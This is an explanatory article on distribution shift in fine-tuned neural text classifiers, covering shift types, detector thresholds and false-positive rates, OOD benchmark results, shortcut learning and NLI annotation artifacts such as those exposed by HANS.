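# Distribution shift in fine-tuned neural text classifiers, and what it means for detecting machine-written text

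## What is distribution shift in text classification?

A text classifier is a program that assigns each text to one of a fixed set of categories. Examples include spam filters, programs that sort product reviews into positive and negative, and detectors, which predict whether a machine wrote a text. Developers usually build a classifier by training a neural network on texts whose correct category they know. The network then has to classify texts from elsewhere, such as another website, a later year, a different group of writers or, for a detector, a language model that did not exist when training ended. Distribution shift is the difference between the process that produced the training texts and the process that produces the texts the classifier is used on.

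Researchers call test texts in-distribution if they come from the same source as the training texts, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if they come from a different one. They usually test a classifier by splitting one collection of texts at random, training on one part and testing on the other. The score measures only in-distribution performance, so a classifier with a nearly perfect score can still do badly on OOD text.

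### From text to decision

The standard method goes back to BERT, a language model from Google. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, first trained the model on unlabelled text, a stage called pretraining, and then adapted it to each task by adding a single output layer. During pretraining, the training procedure hides 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model predicts them from the context on both sides (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, 2026). The result is a pretrained encoder, which turns a text into a vector of numbers called its features.

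BERT represents a whole text as one vector by placing a special marker token in front of the text and taking the final vector at that position. In the base version described in *How to Fine-Tune BERT for Text Classification?* (2019), this vector has 768 entries and the input can hold at most 512 tokens. A detector of this type therefore classifies an essay by its first few hundred words, unless the developer splits up longer texts.

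The output layer is a linear head. It multiplies the feature vector h by a matrix W and adds a constant vector b, which gives one raw score per class. A function called softmax converts the raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(y|x) = softmax(Wh + b)

For the detector of machine-written Turkish news in *From Perceptions To Evidence* (2026), W has two rows (human and machine) and 768 columns, so the head has 1,538 adjustable numbers in all. The encoder is far larger. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds its detectors on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. The smaller version of RoBERTa has 125 million adjustable numbers.

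Training on labelled texts adjusts these numbers step by step to reduce the cross-entropy loss, averaged over all the training texts. For a single text, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. The loss is 0.69 when p is 0.5, only 0.01 when p is 0.99, and 4.6 when the classifier makes a confident mistake and p is 0.01. Fine-tuning changes all the weights, including those of the encoder. A linear probe, which takes less compute, keeps the encoder fixed and trains only the head.

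This loss reaches zero only when the probability of the correct label reaches 1, so training continues to push outputs toward the extremes long after the classifier gets the label right. Some developers counteract this with label smoothing, which sets the target for the correct label below 1. *From Perceptions To Evidence*, for example, uses a target of 0.95.

A detector gives each text a score between 0 and 1 and flags the text as machine-written when the score reaches a threshold. The common default is 0.5. *SENTRA* (2025), a paper on a detector of the same name, calls this default arbitrary, and nothing in the training procedure ties it to a tolerable number of false accusations.

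### What can change

Researchers describe the source of the texts as a probability distribution P(x, y), which gives how often each text x occurs with each label y. Training minimises the average loss on a sample from one such distribution, and the usual statistical guarantees cover new samples from the same distribution. Distribution shift occurs when P(x, y) differs between training and use.

As a definition this is very broad. Michel (2021), in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, points out that it includes a world in which every label has flipped, so that all the positive reviews now count as negative. No classifier could succeed in both worlds. A useful account has to specify which part of the distribution changes and which part stays put, and there are two equivalent ways to take it apart:

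P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x) = P(y) P(x|y)

P(x) is the distribution of texts, P(y) is the share of each label, P(y|x) is the probability of each label for a given text, and P(x|y) is the distribution of texts within each class.

In covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y|x) stays the same. For instance, a sentiment classifier trained on book reviews might be applied to reviews of electronics, which discuss batteries instead of plots, though a glowing review is still positive. This shift would not harm a classifier that had learned P(y|x) correctly for all possible texts. But a classifier learns from a finite sample, and González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, note that the sample may barely cover some regions that later become common. In those regions the classifier extrapolates, and its output may also rest on shortcuts, cues that predict the label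 in the training data but not in general.

Label shift is a change in P(y) while the texts within each class, P(x|y), stay the same. Suppose that a developer trains a detector on equal numbers of human and machine texts, and a school then uses it on essays of which one in ten is machine-written. At first sight nothing about the meaning of the labels has changed. González and colleagues stress, however, that new label shares also alter P(y|x), and a small calculation shows why. Take a type of text that is nine times as common in machine writing as in human writing. With equal shares, the probability that a machine wrote such a text is 0.9. With one machine text in ten, it is 0.5, because the larger number of human writers exactly offsets the ninefold difference. The detector will go on giving 0.9. (Texts that only one class ever produces are an exception, since their label is certain whatever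 the shares.)

The hardest case is concept shift, in which P(y|x) changes because the same words now call for a different label. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a survey of natural language processing, gives the example "it doesn't run", which is a complaint about software but praise for mascara. Michel's example is a slur that members of a minority have reclaimed for use among themselves, so that whether a comment is toxic depends on who wrote it. The labelling rule can also change. If a company decides that only five-star reviews count as positive, every four-star review changes class with no change to its text. A classifier that receives only the text cannot be right both before and after. If the input also states that the product is mascara, "it doesn't run" is no longer ambiguous, and according to the survey, such an indicator can turn a concept shift into a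 covariate shift. Concept shift can also affect detectors, because a new generator (the language model behind a machine-written text) may produce sentences of a kind that only people used to write.

The names are confusing. Label shift is also called "prior probability shift", "target shift" and several other terms, while *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* uses "label shift" for what most authors call concept shift. Checking which probability a paper holds fixed is safer than relying on its terminology.

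Real shifts also mix categories. In the Amazon reviews that González and colleagues use, about 82% of the book reviews are positive but only 70% of the electronics reviews are, if four and five stars count as positive, one and two count as negative, and three-star reviews are excluded. Moving from books to electronics therefore changes both the texts and the label shares. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026), a theoretical paper on shifts that combine the two, reports criticism that neither assumption alone is sufficient for common tasks.

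We can also describe a mixed change by treating the training data as a mixture of sources, each making up some share of the texts. Michel describes sub-population shift as a change in these shares. For example, texts with British spelling might make up 5% of the training data but 60% of the texts the classifier is used on. A source that was absent from the training data is a new domain. "Domain" here means a kind of text defined by its subject, genre or source, such as restaurant reviews or scientific abstracts, although the literature has no precise definition of the term.

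### New classes and new styles

The probabilities alone do not show which features of a text have changed, so *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) divides features into semantic and background ones. Semantic features, such as "best" or "beautifully" in a review, are those whose distribution depends on the label. Background features have the same distribution in every class. For example, the word "movie" is about as frequent in good film reviews as in bad ones. When a sentiment classifier moves from film reviews on IMDB to book reviews on GoodReads, most of the change is in the background features, and the words of praise remain much the same.

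A semantic shift typically brings in a class that the training data did not contain. The paper's example is a dialogue system for booking flights that receives a request for meal vouchers. None of the available labels is correct, and better accuracy among them would not help. What the system needs is novelty detection, the ability to recognise that an input is unlike the training data. (The literature calls this OOD detection, which invites confusion with the detection of machine-written text.)

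Whether a new topic counts as a background change depends on the task. A new subject is a new class for a program that files news stories by subject, but it is background for a sentiment classifier. It should also be background for a detector, because people and machines write about the same things. In most tasks, style is the standard example of a background feature, since an informal review can be as positive as a formal one. A detector, however, has little evidence except the way a text is written, so a change in who the human writers are, or in which model generates the machine text, can alter the features it uses to decide. The division is less clear in practice, and in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) find that changes of genre and changes of population can both involve either kind of feature. They also count adversarial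 examples, inputs that someone alters on purpose to cause an error, as a form of distribution shift.

### Detectors and their measures

Detectors are either supervised or zero-shot. Supervised detectors are classifiers of the type described above, trained on labelled human and machine texts. Zero-shot detectors need no such training and instead compute a score from the probabilities that a language model assigns to the words of a text. *DivScore* (2025) lists several signals they use, including the average log-probability of the words and the rank of each word among the model's predictions. DetectGPT, a well-known example, makes small changes to a text and measures how far its probability falls. The idea, as *On the Effectiveness of LLM-Specific Fine-Tuning for Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2026) explains, is that machine text tends to lie where the generator's log-probability curves downwards,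 so nearby variants are less probable than the original. Binoculars, also zero-shot, compares how predictable the text is to two related language models. Each of these methods still needs a threshold, which someone has to choose using a collection of texts.

At a given threshold, a detector's false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of human-written texts it flags as machine-written, and its true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of machine-written texts it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates but never reduce them, so a TPR means little without the corresponding FPR. Researchers therefore fix the FPR at a low value, often 1%, and report the TPR at that point. Shen and colleagues consider this the more relevant figure for practical use, since deployed detectors run at a fixed threshold and false accusations are harmful.

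TPR and FPR are each measured within a single class, so neither changes under a pure label shift, but the proportion of flagged texts that are human-written does. Imagine a detector with a TPR of 80% at an FPR of 1%, and 10,000 essays of which 100 are machine-written. The detector flags 80 of the machine-written essays and 99 of the 9,900 human ones, so more than half of the flagged essays are human-written. With equal numbers of human and machine essays, only about one flagged essay in eighty would be human-written.

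AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance across all thresholds. The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. AUROC is the probability that a random machine-written text scores higher than a random human-written one, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. *Beyond Easy Wins* (2025) criticises the measure for giving equal weight to every part of the curve, including false-positive rates that no user would accept, and proposes a weighted version in which the weight has fallen by half at a false-positive rate of 5%.

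### Perfect ranking, failed threshold

A more basic limitation is that AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. For example, a detector with a threshold of 0.5 might score four texts from an unfamiliar source, giving the two human texts 0.96 and 0.97 and the two machine texts 0.98 and 0.99. Both machine texts score higher than both human texts, so AUROC is a perfect 1.0. But every score is above 0.5, so the detector flags both human texts and its FPR is 100%.

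A shift can therefore make a classifier's decisions wrong while leaving its ranking intact. In this example, a threshold of 0.975 would separate the two groups without error, but finding that value requires labelled texts from the new source, which detector users seldom have. After some other shifts, no threshold can separate the groups. If the human texts scored 0.96 and 0.99 and the machine texts 0.97 and 0.98, AUROC would drop to 0.5. A shift can also make a detector miss machine texts instead of flagging human ones. *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox* (2026) describes a detector that still ranked short texts from a new domain well but missed many of the machine-written ones at the default threshold of 0.5.

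The TPR at a fixed FPR does not always reveal the problem, because many evaluations use the test labels to choose a new threshold for each test set. In the first example, this procedure would set the threshold between 0.97 and 0.98 and give a TPR of 100%. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026) describes both this procedure and a stricter one. The stricter procedure chooses the threshold on a separate set of development texts, so that the detector flags at most 5% of the human ones, and keeps that threshold for every other test set. The FPR on a new source is then a measured result, and it can be far above 5%.

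Developers who deploy detectors face the same choice without any test labels. *SENTRA* recommends choosing the threshold that gives the desired FPR on web pages from before the release of GPT-2, an early text generator, because practically everything online was then written by humans. However, the chosen FPR holds only for human writing that resembles those pages.

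## How much accuracy do text classifiers lose on text from a new source?

A text classifier may lose no accuracy on text from a new source, or it may lose more than half. Researchers have measured these losses mainly on natural shifts, in which nobody wrote or altered the new texts to fool a model. They usually test classifiers on sentiment classification, toxicity classification (deciding whether a comment is abusive) and natural language inference, or NLI (deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither).

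### Small losses in the early tests

Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, compared thirteen models on seven datasets. To create shifts, they either split one dataset by metadata, such as restaurant reviews by cuisine, or paired two similar datasets, such as short film reviews by critics and long ones by ordinary viewers. The older models included bag-of-words classifiers, which ignore word order, and LSTMs, which read a text one word at a time. The newer ones were pretrained encoders such as BERT and RoBERTa.

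The pretrained models generalized much better. When the task was to rate how similar two sentences from news or image captions are in meaning, an LSTM's score fell by over 35% on out-of-distribution text, while RoBERTa's rose slightly. In natural language inference, a BERT model trained on transcripts of telephone conversations scored 81.4% on other telephone transcripts, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations. Accuracy also changed very little between reviews of different cuisines or different categories of Amazon products.

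These shifts are mild, however, because the telephone calls, letters and conversations all come from one dataset, MNLI, which uses the same labelling rules for every genre.

### Larger losses in BOSS

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, argued that tests of classifiers on text from a new source were too easy. SST and IMDb, a common pair of datasets in these tests, both contain film reviews. A model trained on Amazon reviews scored 92.7% on IMDb, higher than its 90.9% on Amazon.

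They therefore built a benchmark called BOSS, with five tasks and twenty datasets. For each task, they chose a large and varied training dataset, then looked for test datasets from other sources. They measured how similar two datasets were by turning each text into a vector, averaging the vectors in each dataset and taking the cosine of the angle between the averages. Among the dissimilar candidates, they preferred those on which a trained model lost the most accuracy.

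The table below gives the results of standard fine-tuning on nine of the fifteen OOD datasets. It omits four that contain adversarial examples and two with texts written by GPT-3, a large language model. The scores are accuracies for the first three tasks and F1 scores for the last two, which require finding names or answers within a text. F1 combines the share of correct items that the model finds with the share of its answers that are correct.

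| Task | Training source | Score on that source | New source | Score on new source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Amazon reviews | 90.9 | Sentences from film reviews (SST) | 75.2 |
| Sentiment | Amazon reviews | 90.9 | Tweets (SemEval) | 49.9 |
| Toxicity | Online comments | 87.2 | Tweets, many with implied hate | 63.8 |
| NLI | Mixed genres (MNLI) | 89.4 | Contracts | 37.1 |
| Finding names | Wikipedia | 79.9 | Reuters news | 69.1 |
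| Finding names | Wikipedia | 79.9 | Legal texts | 48.0 |
| Finding names | Wikipedia | 79.9 | Social media | 45.5 |
| Finding answers | Wikipedia | 93.1 | CNN news | 63.8 |
| Finding answers | Wikipedia | 93.1 | Quiz questions with search results | 37.5 |

One of the worst losses is on contracts, where the NLI model scores little better than the 33% expected from random guessing among three labels. But the table shows mostly bad cases rather than typical ones, because Yuan and colleagues favoured datasets that cause large drops. The same Amazon model scored 89.3% on Yelp reviews, a loss of less than two points.

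The measure of similarity does not predict the losses well. IMDb and SST both concern films and are about equally similar to Amazon reviews (36.7 and 33.7 on a scale where identical datasets score 100), yet the Amazon model scores 92.7% on IMDb and 75.2% on SST. Two other differences probably matter more. SST consists of single sentences, which contain fewer clues than IMDb's full-length reviews. It also includes neutral sentences, which the model can misclassify, while IMDb has only positive and negative reviews.

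### Harder texts or a real shift?

A classifier can score lower on a new source because the new texts are harder, rather than because of the shift. To separate the two causes, *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with natural shifts, explains that the fair comparison keeps the test texts fixed and changes the training texts. Suppose that a sentiment classifier trained on product reviews scores 91% on reviews and 50% on tweets, and that a second classifier, trained on tweets, scores 70% on the same tweets. The shift then accounts for 20 of the 41 lost points, and the difficulty of tweets accounts for the other 21.

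This comparison requires a large labelled training set from the new source, which researchers rarely have. Most published figures, including those for BOSS, therefore compare one model's scores on two test sets. These figures can overstate the accuracy lost to a shift or, when the new texts are easier, hide it.

Yuan and colleagues' results allow a rough correction for the difficulty of tweets. They also tested gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI chat model, with only an instruction and no labelled examples. It scored 85.6% on Amazon reviews and 68.3% on tweets. Fine-tuning on the wrong source cannot explain this 17-point drop, because the model was not fine-tuned for the task. If tweets are that much harder to classify, then fine-tuning on Amazon reviews accounts for roughly 24 of the 41 points that the fine-tuned model lost.

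*GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared how much models and human annotators lose on text from new sources. It fine-tuned a range of pretrained models on the usual training data for eight standard language tasks, then tested the models on fifteen datasets from elsewhere. On average the models lost 20% of their original score. The best model, ELECTRA-large, fell from 89.2 to 74.6. Human annotators, who saw instructions and a few examples from the original dataset before labelling the new ones, fell from 87.1 to 80.1.

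The humans lost 7 points, while the best model lost nearly 15. Some of the human loss may have occurred because the annotators had to guess the labelling rules of an unfamiliar dataset, but the same problem affects the model. The average also includes a few tests that are not natural shifts, such as HANS, whose designers built it to expose one shortcut. With those reservations, perhaps half of the best model's loss is specific to the model.

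The average covers large differences between tasks, so a single figure for the OOD loss of text classifiers would be misleading. On sentiment, ELECTRA-large scored 94.7% on reviews from new sources, more than the human annotators' 92.4%. On grammatical acceptability, which means judging whether a sentence is well formed, it scored only 37.9, compared with 59.0 for humans, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

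### Losses inside the average

Some losses occur without a new source. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) explains that tests on a new domain usually report the average over all test texts, while tests of sub-population shift focus on the group with the worst results. The gap between the average and worst-group results can be very large.

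WILDS includes comments on online articles from the Civil Comments platform, which a classifier has to label as toxic or non-toxic. Koh and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, and it reached an average accuracy of 92.2%. They also measured accuracy separately on the toxic and the non-toxic comments that mention each of eight identities, including Black, White, Muslim, Christian and LGBTQ people. In the worst of these groups, accuracy was 56.0%, even though all the groups were present in the training data. If the classifier were used on a forum where comments of the worst group were common, its overall accuracy would fall sharply, even though each comment resembled something in its training data.

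Part of the gap may arise because these comments are harder to classify. But when Koh and colleagues retrained the model with extra weight on whichever group it handled worst, accuracy in the worst group rose to 70.0%, so at least 14 of the 36 points came from the training rather than the comments. Earlier research had found that toxicity classifiers learn to associate the mere mention of certain identities with toxicity.

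Results on the second text dataset in WILDS look similar but have a different explanation. Here the classifier predicts how many stars, from one to five, a person gave an Amazon product, and none of the test reviewers appear in the training data. Average accuracy was 71.9%. Koh and colleagues also calculated accuracy for each reviewer, and the reviewer at the 10th percentile had an accuracy of 53.8%. This 18-point gap was about the same for reviewers who did appear in the training data, so unfamiliar reviewers don't explain it. Some people's ratings are hard to infer from what they write; for example, one reviewer gave five stars to some shoes while complaining that the colour fades very quickly.

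### Does a better in-distribution score help?

Yuan and colleagues tested whether the classifier with the best in-distribution score also does best on new sources, as a developer who cannot test on those sources might hope. They varied model size, training length, the amount of training data and the number of trainable weights, then plotted OOD scores against in-distribution scores.

For sentiment, finding names and most of the toxicity tests, the points lay close to a straight line, so classifiers that did better on the original source also did better on the new one. But the slope was less than 1. With a slope of 0.6, for example, a gain of 10 points on the original source would bring only 6 on the new one, and the gap would grow by 4. The gap can therefore widen even as classifiers improve on the new source, and a narrow gap may only mean that a model does poorly on both.

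Other tasks did not follow this pattern. In question answering, OOD scores rose slowly at first, then much faster once in-distribution scores passed a certain point. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the models learned shortcuts first and only later gained knowledge that carried over to new data. For NLI, they report that OOD accuracy first falls and then recovers as in-distribution accuracy rises. Their main example is weak evidence, because the test is adversarial and all the OOD scores lie between about 28% and 38%, which is near chance. On adversarially altered toxic comments, OOD accuracy fell throughout as in-distribution accuracy rose.

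Yang and colleagues also found a roughly linear relation between in-distribution scores and scores on new sources for most of their tasks. The exception was paraphrase recognition, where models with better in-distribution scores tended to do worse on new sources. In-distribution accuracy is therefore a reasonable way to choose between sentiment classifiers, but it is unreliable for some other tasks. It does not predict how large the loss will be in either case.

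### Model size and pretraining

Larger models generally score higher on text from both familiar and new sources, but they don't necessarily lose less accuracy between the two. Hendrycks and colleagues found that larger versions of BERT and of ALBERT, a related encoder, had no smaller gap than the small versions. Compression could widen the gap, as it did for DistilBERT.

Yang and colleagues found mixed benefits from using larger models. T5, a pretrained model from Google, lost 18.6% of its score in a version with 61 million parameters and 17.0% in one with 738 million, a small improvement for a model twelve times as large. ELECTRA improved more with size, losing 21.1% in its medium version and 16.3% in its large one. Still larger models do not seem to help with the worst cases. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned a T5 model with three billion parameters on Amazon reviews, and it scored 50.9% on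 tweets, compared with 49.9% for a version about a quarter of its size. It scored slightly lower than the smaller version on sentences from film reviews.

Pretraining appears to matter at least as much. RoBERTa has nearly the same design as BERT but was pretrained on more text, and Hendrycks and colleagues found it more robust than the large version of BERT. In tests by Yang and colleagues, even the small RoBERTa scored higher on new sources (68.7) than the large BERT (65.8), which is more than twice its size.

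The amount of pretraining text cannot fully explain BERT's greater robustness. BERT learned from about 3 billion tokens. Several of the older models used GloVe word vectors as input, which were trained on about 840 billion tokens, yet those models were far less robust. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the variety of the text and the pretraining task also contribute, but they did not test these factors separately.

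### Which old tests still measure something?

Many papers on this subject reuse the same pairs of training and test datasets. Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, collected the pairs from 177 papers published between 2020 and 2022 and kept 101 of them. They fine-tuned and tested 19 models on these pairs, ranging from 60 million to 13 billion parameters.

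For 14 of the pairs, at least one model exceeded 90% on the original source and lost no more than 3% on the new one. Gupta and colleagues conclude that further work on these pairs is unlikely to reveal much about OOD robustness. The criterion is generous because only one of the 19 models has to meet it, but a small model did so for most of the 14 pairs.

Models still fail on many other pairs, including almost all those for claim verification (checking a statement against evidence) and for recognising paraphrases. No reading comprehension model scored above 90 while keeping a similar score on new sources. On questions about CNN news articles, the best result was 66.6, hardly better than the 63.8 in BOSS, although some of the models were much larger.

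Sentiment and NLI offered the least room for improvement. This seems to conflict with the BOSS results because the two studies chose their dataset pairs differently. Gupta and colleagues evaluated pairs that were already popular with researchers, while Yuan and colleagues searched for difficult ones. A classifier that scores well on a familiar pair of review datasets may still do poorly on tweets.

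### Large language models

Since 2023, many developers have stopped fine-tuning a classifier for each task and instead describe the task to a large language model in a prompt. Such a model has no training set for the task to overfit. Yuan and colleagues concluded that fine-tuned models were better on text from the original source, but that large language models with a few examples in the prompt were the better choice for text from new sources.

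Their figures support the first half of this conclusion more clearly than the second. On the Amazon reviews and MNLI, gpt-3.5-turbo scored 5 and 21 points below the fine-tuned models. With instructions alone, it beat them on four of the nine naturally collected OOD datasets in the table above: both sentiment datasets, the contracts and the quiz questions. It lost on the other five, including the hateful tweets and all three name-finding tests. Much of its advantage in the study came from the adversarial datasets.

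These models are several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models perform. Recent work has not produced an equally clear comparison. Kumar and Mishra (2025), in *Robustness in Large Language Models*, still list a significant drop on OOD text as an open problem, but they cite a 2022 study for it. *aiXamine* (2025), a test suite for large language models, bases one of its OOD tests on sentences from SST-2, a version of the old film-review dataset, and changes their style, for example by replacing "do" with "doth". This measures tolerance of odd wording more than performance on text from a new source.

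It is also hard to know whether a dataset is new to a large language model, because the model was trained on much of the public internet and its developer usually does not disclose exactly what the training data included. A dataset that is new to a fine-tuned BERT may have been in the larger model's training data, perhaps with its labels. Yuan and colleagues point out that one can be sure only of a shift in time, which requires test texts published after the model's training data ends.

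*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) studies how real users' prompts change while a model is in service, rather than comparing fixed pairs of datasets. This is closer to how people now use these models, but it studies a different question from BOSS. The size of the accuracy gap for prompted models in 2026 is therefore not well established. The older measurements are still relevant to fine-tuned encoders, including the detectors built on RoBERTa.

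### Cheap and expensive shifts

*Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) distinguishes diversity shift from correlation shift, which helps to sort these results. In a diversity shift, a broader version of covariate shift, the new texts are of a kind that the training data did not cover. In a correlation shift, a shortcut stops predicting the label or begins to predict the opposite one.

A change of subject within one kind of text is mostly a diversity shift, and it tends to reduce accuracy only slightly. Classifiers lost little accuracy when moved between cuisines, between types of product, or from Amazon to Yelp. Koh and colleagues also tried splitting Amazon reviews by category and by time, and Yelp reviews by user and by time. They left many of these splits out of WILDS because accuracy dropped only modestly. Published benchmarks therefore contain fewer harmless shifts than a developer is likely to meet.

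The toxicity results are the clearest naturally occurring example of a correlation shift that greatly reduces accuracy. Mentions of an identity are a misleading cue in some groups of comments, and the loss of accuracy depends on how common those groups are where the classifier is used.

Accuracy can fall even more when the form of the text changes, as when a classifier moves from reviews to tweets, or from sentence pairs to whole contracts. These shifts are harder to categorize because several things change at once. Tweets are shorter than reviews and use different words, and people may not mark a neutral opinion in the same way. Such combinations can matter. Koh and colleagues found that accuracy on satellite images differed between regions of the world only when the test images also came from later years, so testing for one change at a time would have missed the differences.

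## Why do classifiers learn cues that stop working elsewhere?

Training strengthens a classifier's reliance on any feature that predicts the label in the training texts, whatever the reason for the connection. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Text Classification* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the review "Jonny's movies are great". The word "great" makes this review positive. But if most of the training reviews that mention Jonny happen to be positive, his name also predicts the label, and a classifier that relies on it may label "Cathy's movies are great" as negative. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) argues that many failures of neural networks are symptoms of this problem, which it calls shortcut learning.

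### How training favours shortcuts

Take a classifier with two labels, 0 and 1. Let p be the probability that it gives to label 1, and y the correct label. Each training step changes the weight of a feature h in the linear head in proportion to the average, over the training texts, of

(y − p) × h

The factor y − p is the classifier's current error on a text, so the weight rises if the feature is strong mainly in texts where p is too low. The formula does not depend on why the feature and the label occur together.

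A shortcut can also make better cues harder to learn. Once it brings p close to y on most texts, the small errors left on those texts barely change any other weight. Only the texts where the shortcut fails still push the classifier toward a different rule, and there may be few of them. In fine-tuning, the same errors change the features as well as the weights on them.

### An example with two cues

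Suppose the two labels are equally common and each text contains two cues. A shortcut points to the correct label in 95% of the training texts, and a cue based on meaning does so in 85%. Suppose also that the cues are independent given the label, so an error in one doesn't change the chance of an error in the other. Li and colleagues make the same assumption when they separate a dataset's biased features from those that generalise.

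Under this assumption, we can add the evidence from the two cues as log-odds. The shortcut contributes ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 and the meaning-based cue ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73. When both point to the same label, the total is about 4.7, which corresponds to a probability of 0.99. When they conflict, the difference of 1.21 still favours the shortcut's label, with a probability of 0.77. The most accurate rule therefore follows the shortcut whenever the cues conflict, and is right 95% of the time. The meaning-based cue changes the classifier's confidence but not its decisions.

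Now suppose we run the classifier on texts from a new source, where the shortcut agrees with the label only half the time. The same rule scores 50%, while the meaning-based cue alone would have scored 85%. The classifier is also overconfident. When the cues agree, it still gives a probability of 0.99, but it is now right in only 85% of those cases. If the shortcut always pointed to the wrong label, the rule would score 0%.

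An in-distribution test would not reveal this, because the shortcut rule would score 10 points higher than the rule that works in both places. More training data from the same source would not help either, since the shortcut is the better predictor in that data.

### What the theory guarantees

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on a classifier's error on text from a new source. Let H be the set of classifiers that training can choose from. For a classifier h in this set, let ε_S(h) be its error rate on the original source and ε_T(h) its error rate on the new one. Then

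ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d(S, T) + λ

The middle term, ½d(S, T), measures how much the texts from the two sources differ. It is the largest difference, across all pairs of classifiers in H, between how often a pair disagrees on one source and how often it disagrees on the other. The last term, λ, is the lowest total error, ε_S + ε_T, that any single classifier in H achieves on the two sources. If λ is large, no classifier in H does well on both.

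To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier with the lowest total error. On the new source, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where h and h* disagree. They disagree there at most ½d(S, T) more often than on the original source. On the original source, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding the three error rates and ½d(S, T) gives the bound.

In the two-cue example, the cues conflict in 18.5% of the original texts and 50% of the new ones, so the middle term is 0.315. The meaning-based rule has an error rate of 0.15 on each source, which makes λ 0.30. For the shortcut rule, the bound is 0.05 + 0.315 + 0.30 = 0.665, and the true error is 0.50. For the meaning-based rule, the bound is 0.765, and the true error is only 0.15. Both errors are below their bounds, but the shortcut rule has the lower bound despite its higher true error. This happens because the middle term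 and λ are the same for every classifier in H, so the bounds differ only by the error on the original source, which is lower for the shortcut rule.

The bound overstates most losses because it covers the worst classifier and the most harmful change that the measured difference allows. Much of the difference between two sources may lie in features that a given classifier doesn't use. Ben-David and colleagues estimate the difference by training a second classifier to tell which source a text came from. If it is almost always right, as one would expect with reviews and tweets, the middle term is close to 1 and any error rate satisfies the bound. Measuring λ is also a problem because it requires labelled text from the new source.

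When we estimate the difference from a finite sample, the theorem adds a term for sampling error, which grows with the complexity of H. Ben-David and colleagues tested their ideas on Amazon reviews, using linear classifiers with 1,600 words and word pairs. With 5,000 unlabelled reviews per product type, the sampling term alone is almost 10, although no error rate can exceed 1. They left this term out and did not present the remaining figures as estimates of the true error.

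The theory did predict the right direction in those tests. Classifiers trained on product types that were easier to tell apart from clothing made more errors on clothing reviews. But the BOSS results showed that similarity between texts does not always predict the loss.

### Shortcuts that annotators leave behind

Some of the best-documented shortcuts come from natural language inference, where they arose from how researchers collected the data. For two large datasets, SNLI and MNLI, researchers showed crowd workers a sentence (the premise) and asked them to write three more (the hypotheses). One had to be definitely true given the premise (entailment), one possibly true (neutral) and one definitely false (contradiction).

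*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) calls the patterns left by the workers' writing habits annotation artifacts. Many workers wrote a contradiction by adding a negation, so words such as "nobody" and "never" predict that label. For entailment, they often chose a more general word, such as "animal" for "dog". Neutral hypotheses tend to be longer because workers added a cause or a purpose. The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits, since the example in SNLI's instructions turned a caption about two dogs running through a field into "There are animals outdoors".

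Gururangan and colleagues measured the artifacts by training a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. Judging whether one sentence follows from another requires reading both, so this classifier should do no better than always choosing the most common label, which scores 34% on SNLI and 35% on MNLI. It scored 67% on SNLI and 54% on MNLI.

They then divided the test examples into easy ones, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three full NLI models scored 87.6% on the easy MNLI examples and 64.1% on the hard ones. This gap suggests that the model used the artifacts, although the hard examples may be difficult for other reasons. The model clearly used the premise as well, because the hypothesis-only classifier scores 0% on the hard examples by definition.

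Deleting the easy examples would not reliably remove the shortcut. If we delete every contradiction that contains "no", the word then predicts the other two labels. Each example is correct on its own, and the shortcut comes only from how often words and labels occur together.

### HANS and the word-overlap shortcut

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) tested whether NLI models judge entailment by matching words. Its test set, HANS, has 1,000 sentence pairs generated from each of 30 templates. HANS targets three simple rules, or heuristics, each of which is right for half of its pairs and wrong for the other half. The table shows the accuracy of a BERT model trained on MNLI.

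| Heuristic | What it assumes | Pair on which it fails | BERT where heuristic is right | BERT where heuristic is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. / The doctor paid the actor. | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | A premise entails any unbroken string of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. / The actor danced. | 99% | 4% |
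| Constituent | A premise entails any complete grammatical unit within it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. / The artist slept. | 98% | 16% |

HANS uses only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so guessing would score 50%. The same model scored 84% on the MNLI test set. Crowd workers averaged 76% on HANS and linguists 97%. The crowd workers' accuracy was almost the same on pairs with either label (75% and 77%), so they were not following the heuristics.

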